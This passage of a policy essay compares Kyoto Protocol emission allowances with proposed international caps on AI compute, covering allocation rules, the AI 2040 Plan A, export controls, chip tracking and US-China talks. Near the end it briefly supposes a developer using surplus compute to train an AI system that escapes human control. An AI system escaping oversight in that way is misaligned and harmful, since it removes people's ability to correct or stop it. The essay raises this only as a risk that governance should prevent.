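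This kind of limit has no quota to grandfather, but it still affects countries differently. It most restricts the country with the largest training runs, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. The ceiling alone, however, leaves each country with the chips it has. A country with seven times as many chips as its rival can carry out seven times as many permitted runs and run seven times as many copies of existing AI systems.

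The draft agreement would also have governments locate existing chips, bring them under monitoring and track new ones. The aim is to catch forbidden training runs, but a quota system would need the same inventory.

### A growth cap: Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tells a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. It presents this policy, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction.

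Plan A combines a uniform ceiling with a cap on totals. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the ceiling limits how capable AI systems may become, and the two countries raise it together, at the same rate. He thinks China would accept partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it.

The cap on totals covers robots and compute. Member countries agree to let production of both grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032, the American limit is 80 million robots and the computing power of 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe a compute cap-and-trade system that limits growth to one doubling a year. They may mean growth of the whole economy, since they put the scenario's economic growth at about 85% a year.

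Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that each government would auction its permits and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. In the scenario, a robot permit costs about $200,000 in 2032. If every robot needs one, the American quota alone would be worth $16 trillion, so a change of a few percentage points would mean an enormous sum.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives a reason to take such prices seriously. It argues that if AI can do all essential work, physical capital such as chips and robots becomes the main bottleneck to growth, and its owners eventually receive nearly all income. Permits to own chips would then be a claim on most of what the economy earns. They would be worth much less if AI doesn't replace human labor almost completely.

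A fourfold limit would be loose at the current pace of growth. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continued, countries would have allowances to spare and the permits would be nearly worthless. But Plan A assumes that AI-run industry would otherwise expand much faster by the 2030s.

A common growth rate amounts to grandfathering if each country starts from what it already has, even though the rule sounds neutral. Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, and both use the full fourfold increase. A year later they have 288 and 40. The United States still has 7.2 times as much as China, and the absolute gap has grown from 62 units to 248.

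The deal would be different for countries other than the United States and China, which would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these produce. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture that the plan does not strictly need, because no other country could do much with AI on its own. The two powers would therefore decide how much these countries receive for taking part.

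### Allowances for companies

Two other proposals copy carbon markets more closely, but deal with companies rather than countries.

Bornstein and Bedi want to limit the power that companies use to run AI models for customers. They leave training alone because they fear that a cap on all compute would damage research. A governing body would hand out allowances free, since companies might otherwise move abroad to avoid the cost. The two researchers compare two ways of deciding how many each company gets:

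*grandfathering: allowances = past use × a factor below 1*

*benchmarking: allowances = current output × benchmark × adjustment*

They choose benchmarking, which sets a company's allowances by multiplying its output by a benchmark. Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company would need for each operation. If two companies each perform 100 operations and the benchmark is one unit of power per operation, both receive 100 allowances. The company that needs only 80 units of power sells 20 allowances to the one that needs 120.

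This is not grandfathering, but it also favours whoever is already large. Bornstein and Bedi defend that result, arguing that it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, only as many allowances as a small start-up. If governments applied the rule worldwide, most allowances would go to American companies, and an efficiency benchmark would hurt Chinese companies further. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured by power but only 5% measured by performance, so its chips use about 2.3 times as much power per operation as the world average. If the benchmark were the world average, a typical Chinese company that needed 230 allowances would receive 100.

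The proposal includes a simple model of how much compute a company would use:

*operations = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))*

Here *a* is the cost of an operation, *b* is the price of the allowance it requires, and *k* describes how quickly results improve as a company uses more operations. If *k* and *a* are both 1, the company performs one unit of operations when allowances are free and half a unit when they cost 3. The formula doesn't include the number of allowances the company receives, so, as Coase's argument implies, the initial division doesn't affect how much compute it uses.

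But this holds only if the shares are fixed, and benchmarking does not fix them. A company that performs more operations gets more allowances, so it has a reason to expand, and nobody sets a firm total in advance.

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a firm cap on total compute, but only for training runs that a regulator considers high-stakes. Developers would need permits for the compute they use, and could trade them. Safer developers would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. A run of 100 units might require 80 permits if independent evaluators judged the developer's safeguards to be strong, and 150 if they judged the safeguards to be weak.

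Christoph would auction at least some of the permits and spend the revenue on auditing and evaluation in countries that lack the capacity. The permits would go to the highest bidders, so no one would have to decide how many each country deserves. But governments would still have to divide the money, and he gives no formula for that. American companies would probably buy most of the permits, since they can afford the largest training runs.

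### The American limits of January 2025

President Biden's administration came closer than any other government to setting national compute quotas when it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025. These export rules limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import.

The rules sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, faced no national limit. China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Every other country got the same basic quota of about 50,000 H100s in total for 2025 to 2027. These countries could get more by reaching an agreement with the US government, and large cloud companies could apply for separate permission. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same basic quota as Switzerland, with 9 million.

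The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before most of its requirements applied, so there is no evidence of how its national limits would have worked. The framework does show that a government was willing to write such limits and to base them on a country's relations with Washington rather than its existing use, population or need.

Unlike a compute treaty, it also did not need the importing countries' agreement, because the United States controlled the supply. The United States set no limit on its own chips, and a country could not sell an unused quota. In a treaty, the United States would have to accept a limit too, and would care a great deal about how the other countries calculated it.

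### Whose chips are they?

The most recent national figures come from Epoch AI, which combined customs records with data on domestic production. In October 2026 it estimated that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

These figures count chips by location, and counting them by owner would favour the United States even more. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That share includes their data centres abroad but excludes chips owned by many other American companies.

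The choice would matter even more under Plan A. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes China building its new data centres in Canada and the United States building its own in Mongolia, so that each side could easily move against the other's chips if the deal collapsed. If allowances followed location, Canada would receive the allowances for China's data centres.

Governments could also count compute by who uses it, though use is harder to trace. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which American rules generally allow. Counting by ownership or location would not credit China for that compute.

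The choice of unit also makes a large difference. The two Chinese shares mentioned earlier, 11.5% by power and about 5% by performance, come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. A cap measured in gigawatts would therefore give China more than twice the share of allowances that a cap measured in operations would, for the same chips.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute China had. China could get allowances for these chips only if its government declared them and the United States agreed to reward purchases that US law forbids. If the two sides left the chips out, China's initial allowances would cover about a third less compute than it uses.

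Finally, governments would have to choose a baseline date. If the world's stock of AI compute grows as fast as sales, multiplying by 2.5 each year, a baseline from one year ago would cover 40% of today's compute, and one from two years ago would cover 16%. An early baseline would be hardest on countries that have only recently begun to build large data centres. A late one would give every country a reason to buy as many chips as it could before the baseline date. Hardly any country's compute is falling, so an early date is unlikely to be as generous to anyone as the 1990 baseline was to Russia.

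### One cap, three divisions

Suppose the world has AI compute equivalent to 100 million H100s, and governments freeze it at that level. They issue 100 million allowances, each of which lets its holder own one H100 or the equivalent. The total is a round number for illustration. The shares in the table's first row come from Epoch AI's figures for where compute is located. The second row uses shares of world population, which are about 4% for the United States and about 17% for China. The third uses Europe 2031's forecast for 2031.

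| Allowances in millions, divided by | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Population | 4 | 17 | 79 |
| Projected need in 2031 | 69 | 15 | 16 |

The United States does best if governments divide the cap by existing stock of chips, because it can keep using all its chips without buying allowances. If they divide it by population, the United States gets allowances for only 4 million of its 72 million chips and must switch off the other 68 million or buy allowances for them. At an illustrative price of $1,000 per chip per year, buying allowances for all 68 million would mean paying other countries $68 billion a year.

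China would also gain from a population rule, but it would receive only 7 million allowances more than it needs for its existing chips. Large countries with few chips would gain the most. India would get almost 18 million allowances, about as many as all countries outside the United States and China would receive together under the first rule.

Dividing the cap by projected need would change the allocation little. The United States would lose 3 million allowances and China would gain 5 million. Part of China's gain arises because Europe 2031 measures compute by power, which makes China's share look larger. China already has about 11% of the total on that measure, so its share would rise by about 4 points.

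The forecast also describes what companies will probably build rather than what countries need. American export controls make it harder for China to buy or produce advanced chips, which reduces both its existing stock and its projected one. If governments based allowances on either figure, the controls would also lower China's quota, and China would have a strong argument that it was being punished twice.

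Europe's allocation would depend heavily on the forecast used. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe will have about 5% of the world's compute in 2031 if its policies don't change, but 15% if it decides to build much more. That increase would reduce the American share by about 9 percentage points and China's by about 1.5. The project also compares Europe's compute with its share of the world economy, about 25%. A European negotiator could therefore cite one of these figures to support a request for 5, 15 or 25 million allowances.

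Governments would also use announced data centres to bargain for allowances. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India have announced projects totalling almost 24 gigawatts, more than Europe is expected to have in 2031. Europe 2031 warns that large projects like these may never be finished. If planned data centres earned allowances, governments would have a reason to announce more of them.

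Giving out half the allowances by existing stock and half by population would not help much either. The United States would receive 38 million, China 13.5 million and everyone else 48.5 million, so the United States would still have to buy allowances for almost half its chips.

A cap that grows, as in Plan A, leaves more room for agreement. Suppose the total rises from 100 million to 400 million. Each country keeps allowances for the chips it has, and governments divide the 300 million new allowances by population. The United States then has 84 million, China 61 million and everyone else 255 million. No country has to switch off any chips, but the American share falls from 72% to 21%. Whether the United States would accept that depends on whether it cares more about keeping its chips or its lead.

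### Each country's favourite rule

The United States leads in compute, so it would benefit from grandfathered compute allowances. China leads in robots, and the two countries' interests differ there.

An early reviewer of Plan A expected the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country has when it signs, while a per-capita limit would reduce China's lead. The reviewer saw no obvious compromise and expected further disputes over what counts as a robot.

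The objection is sound, but a limit per head would not help the United States much. China has about four times as many people, so it would receive about four times as many robot permits. The rule would reduce China's lead only if China already has more than four times as many robots. American negotiators would probably reject both rules and look for another, such as allocating permits in proportion to economic output.

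Each government would therefore want to grandfather whatever it already had most of, and neither is likely to defend grandfathering, or equal shares per person, as a general principle. The United States would argue that existing stock is the natural baseline for chips but an unfair one for robots. China would probably argue the reverse for as long as it led in robots.

This suggests a trade in which both countries accept existing stock as the baseline for both caps, so the United States keeps its lead in chips and China keeps its lead in robots. They could make this trade only if they negotiated the two caps together. The reviewer would leave robots out of the main agreement and return to them a year or two later. That would simplify the first deal but leave China with nothing to offset America's 72 million chips.

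## Does the Kyoto lesson hold for compute?

The Kyoto lesson holds only partly for compute. Russia had spare allowances because its emissions fell after 1990, whereas the world's AI compute has roughly tripled each year, so a limit based on past use would restrict it immediately. Spare compute allowances could also do more harm than spare emission allowances, because a leading developer could buy them and train a larger model. The lesson about trade concessions is more applicable, since access to advanced chips could persuade countries to join a compute treaty, as easier WTO terms helped persuade Russia to ratify Kyoto.

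The growth rates and the size of China's undeclared stock come from published estimates, and researchers have proposed chip access as a reward for joining. The claims about how countries would trade, save or inflate their allowances are mostly inferences from Kyoto, because no government has issued tradable compute allowances.

### A past baseline would bind at once

The computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, Epoch AI estimates. In 2025 it tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose a country's compute grows at that rate for two years after the baseline date:

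*compute after two years: 100 × 3 × 3 = 900*

*allowances at 100% of the baseline: 100*

*share of its compute the country could keep using: 100 ÷ 900 = 11%*

Russia, with the same 100% limit, needed only 67% of its allowances.

Some developers have grown even faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Allowances based on its 2023 compute would have covered 6% of its 2025 compute.

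To give the country in the example as much room as Russia had, negotiators would have to set its limit at about 1,340% of the baseline. Kyoto's surplus was accepted partly because 1990 looked like a neutral base year. Negotiators of a compute treaty could not present such a high limit as a side effect of the base year, and opponents would notice the extra room in the first draft.

A surplus would be less conspicuous under a rule that lets limits grow. If Plan A's fourfold annual growth limit applied to a country's total compute, and that compute only tripled each year, a country that started with 100 allowances and used them all would have 1,600 after two years and need 900. Its surplus would be 44% of its allowances, a larger share than Russia had.

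A country could also end up with surplus allowances if its compute use fell. Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in AI investment may not continue after 2026. xAI's own use has already dropped at one site, because in 2026 it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. If governments had grandfathered allowances based on use before that deal, xAI would have kept allowances for chips it no longer used.

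Finally, governments might count chips rather than computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful. A country with steady needs could replace 100 of the older chips with 83 of the newer ones and sell 17 allowances. Most countries' needs are growing much faster than that, so they would probably keep the allowances and use them all. The cap would then allow more computing power even though no country had a surplus to sell.

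Counting operations instead of chips would only partly solve this. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's index. Each unit of compute could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2012 warms the climate about as much as one emitted in 1990.

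### What a buyer could do with spare compute

A Japanese company that bought a spare Kyoto allowance could emit one more tonne, which added very slightly to emissions that had been building up for two centuries. A million allowances had much the same effect on the climate whether one company bought them all or they were spread across a million companies.

With compute, it matters a great deal who uses the surplus. Suppose ten countries each have spare compute equivalent to 200,000 H100s. Local companies might use it for translation or medical research. But if a developer with 2 million H100s rents all of it, the developer has the equivalent of 4 million and can put twice as many operations into a training run of the same length.

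Anthropic's deal with xAI shows that leading developers will pay for other companies' chips. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of a second site, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a little over a million at the end of 2025.

If governments froze the world's total AI compute but allowed free trading, the largest training runs could still grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the two companies could expand about fivefold by outbidding everyone else.

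But a compute allowance is only a permission, and its buyer still needs chips. The chips also have to work together, which is easier at one site than at ten. Developers want that concentration, since the record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A compute ceiling on each training run, as Scher and colleagues propose, would remove much of the danger, but it would not stop a company from using bought allowances to run millions more copies of an existing model.

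### Limits on trading, banking and expiry

Governments could restrict what happens to spare allowances from the start, which Kyoto's members attempted only at Doha, after years of argument. Each restriction would make a surplus safer but also less attractive to the country that receives it:

| Rule | What it would prevent | What it would cost the seller |
|---|---|---|
| No sales between countries | A developer buying up other countries' surplus | All its income from sales |
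| A limit on each developer's purchases | One developer combining several countries' surplus | Some income, because the keenest buyers could not buy more |
| Bought allowances valid only for serving customers | Larger training runs | Some income, because developers could not use them for research |
| Allowances expire after a year | A country saving up for one very large run | The chance to wait for a better price |

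The third rule resembles one that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, supports for companies. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests limits such as requiring companies to devote 80% of their compute to customers and only 20% to research. Inspectors would need to be able to tell the two uses apart.

Banking is riskier for compute than for emissions. Suppose a country receives a million allowances a year, each good for running one chip for a year, and uses half of them for four years. If it can bank the rest, it will be allowed to run 3 million chips in the fifth year. Annual expiry would prevent this, and countries would lose little by it, since Russia gained nothing from being able to wait for a better price.

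Making allowances expire would not stop the chips themselves from piling up. Kokotajlo points out that if a deal collapsed after some years, developers would resume the race with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. Under Plan A, each side would therefore be able to destroy the other's new data centres. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that data centres this exposed might tempt a government to strike first or act on a false alarm. If he is right, a slower build-up would be safer than a large one that the other side could destroy, and generous allowances would make it harder to keep the build-up slow.

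### Building up before the treaty

When governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, its baseline year, 1990, was already seven years past. They could dispute their 1990 figures or ask for a different baseline year, but they could no longer raise their 1990 emissions. A compute treaty could get the same protection by using old data, but its limits would then be far too tight. A future baseline would avoid that problem but give every country a reason to build more compute before the baseline date.

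Suppose two rival countries each have 100 units of compute, and governments announce in January that they will divide a fixed cap in proportion to each country's stock in December. If one country triples its stock to 300 and the other doubles its stock to 200, the first gets 60% of the allowances instead of half. If both triple their stocks, each still gets half, but together they have 600 units instead of 200. If the cap is instead the sum of the national stocks, as Kyoto's total was the sum of its national limits, the buildup also raises the cap.

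This is an inference, but Kyoto offers some evidence for it. The Russian chemical plants that earned credits for destroying waste gas began to produce much more of it when the extra gas earned them more credits.

Governments could avoid the worst of both choices by basing each country's share on a past date and the total on a current figure. A country with 10% of the world's compute on a date before the talks began would receive 10% of whatever cap they agreed, however much it built in the meantime. Growth common to all countries would cancel out. Countries that had only just begun to build would still lose, and would need extra allowances or some other compensation.

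### Checking what countries declare

A country that receives an allowance for each chip has a reason to declare too many chips before the baseline date and too few afterwards. It might count broken or obsolete chips at first and later hide new ones. Kyoto's inspectors could compare reported emissions with fuel statistics, but public records of AI chips are much less complete.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The gap between its low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is about two thirds of China's entire estimated stock. Kyoto's negotiators could leave much of the uncertainty over Russia's forests out of the count, but a compute treaty could hardly leave out smuggled chips, because they train models as well as other chips do.

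Trade records can reveal some of the gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the mismatch cannot show where the chips are now.

New chips would be easier to track. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording every transfer in a registry. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could check chips at random and estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. The registry would miss chips that Huawei makes in China unless China joined.

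Kokotajlo's team is more optimistic about the existing stock. It estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one. Friedman replies that governments would still have to trust each other's first declarations, and that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet, by the project's own assessment. Trust in first declarations matters especially for grandfathering, because a false baseline would give a country extra allowances for as long as the treaty lasted.

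### Who could block a compute treaty?

If a compute treaty copied Kyoto's 55% rule and counted chips by location, the United States, with 72%, could bring it into force alone. The other countries could not do so without the United States. China, with about 10%, would have no formal veto.

In practice, China would still be pivotal. Whatever the treaty's threshold, the United States would probably insist on China's participation, because it would hardly limit its own developers while its main rival remained unrestricted. American senators objected to Kyoto for a similar reason.

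It is less clear how much China would want a deal. One critic of Plan A argues that China may see no need for such an intrusive agreement, because it is a rising power, only about eight months behind in AI and ahead in robots, batteries and electricity. A co-author of the plan at the AI Futures Project concedes that this would weaken the case for China to join, but expects whichever side is falling behind to want a deal more. China is well behind on hardware, at least. The Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI examined has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre.

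Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that much of China's progress follows from American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If so, China's absence from an agreement would do less harm at first, and the United States would have less reason to offer China large concessions to sign.

The countries that supply the chip industry matter more than their own stocks suggest. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and notes that many steps in making advanced chips can each be done by only one to three companies. A Kyoto-style threshold would give the Netherlands almost no weight, though factories abroad depend on its lithography machines to print advanced chips. Friedman expects these countries to bargain for technology, exemptions and security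 guarantees. Kyoto had one indispensable holdout after 2002, but a compute treaty could have several at once, each controlling something the others can't replace.

### Chip access in place of WTO entry

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety standards for advanced AI and check whether countries met them. Only countries that did could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. In terms of the participation condition, chip access is a linked concession for countries that join, and denying it to the others makes staying out less attractive.

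This reward has an advantage over the EU's concession to Russia, because the supplier can keep withholding it. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. A country that broke the rules would soon fall behind. He also describes chips that would slow down or stop unless they kept receiving a signed approval. But a cautious government might refuse to build its economy on chips that foreigners could switch off.

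A concession on chip access would give a new member the same thing the treaty limits. Cheaper gas for Russian factories did little direct damage to Kyoto's aim, but more chips for a new member would add to the world's compute unless they fit within a cap. Under a cap, the member would need both allowances and access to chips. If China received allowances for 17 million H100s but could not buy or make the chips, it could only leave the allowances unused or sell them, perhaps to American developers.

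Belfield's plan suits countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import chips and cannot easily replace their suppliers. He thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage. Still, he points out that his agreement, unlike the existing controls, would offer China a way to regain access.

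American conduct in 2026 has made that offer harder to believe. Stan reported in September that chips the United States had licensed for China were still not moving (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department required licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and for data centre operators that offer large amounts of compute to Chinese clients (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026). Tighter controls give Washington more to concede later, but they also encourage China to make its own chips, which would reduce the value of the concession.

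Friedman thinks Beijing might prefer weaker AI under its own control even if it understood the dangers. He also thinks the access to technology that would attract China is the concession American politicians would be least willing to make. The EU faced a milder version of this problem in 2004, when its concession on gas prices hurt some manufacturers but did not help a military rival.

Countries with few chips might care more about sharing AI's benefits. Belfield's agency would help members with training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which had 178 members when he wrote, similarly promotes civilian nuclear power while inspecting nuclear sites. France's national AI commission had also proposed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI. Such help would create no tradable surplus, and donors could stop paying if a country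 cheated. But a small fund would not persuade a country that expected to earn billions by hosting data centres outside the treaty.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

By early December 2026, the United States and China had begun to discuss AI but had announced no limit on compute. Chinese and American officials discussed AI in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026).

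Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that major disputes over chips and export controls remained. The two leaders expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

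These talks at least make it practical to link trade and AI, since some of the same people handle both, much as Gref handled both WTO entry and Kyoto for Russia in 2004. Bessent, for example, announced both the extension of the trade truce and the understanding on military AI. Nothing public suggests that either side has offered chips in return for limits on compute.

### Is a generous compute baseline worth the risk?

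The rapid growth of compute is a good argument for generous limits, and one that Kyoto's negotiators did not have. Russia's surplus lasted through the whole commitment period because its emissions stayed low. If a country's compute triples each year, a limit at twice its present use binds in less than eight months, and one at ten times its present use binds in about two years. Governments could offer such a limit to persuade countries to sign, and inspections could begin at once, before the limit binds. Russia's Kyoto limit was loose, but it still brought the country's emissions under regular outside review.

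But those two years might be the dangerous ones. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A country nearing its limit could also demand a higher one or leave the treaty, as Russia refused a second set of limits. Headroom is therefore safer if the treaty fixes the later, tighter limits before anyone receives the first allowances.

Opponents of a generous baseline can also point out that compute has no equivalent of Kyoto's final accounting, in which countries could use allowances and credits to cover excess emissions. If a developer used surplus compute to train a system that escaped human control, smaller training runs elsewhere would not undo the damage.

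Defenders could reasonably answer that a ceiling on each run, a ban on sales to leading developers and annual expiry would keep most of the surplus out of such a system. But these rules would also remove most of a surplus's value to its holder. Spare allowances would then reassure a country that it could grow, and it would gain little else from them. Russia already had that reassurance in 2002 and still held out for better trade terms, so China would probably ask for more too.
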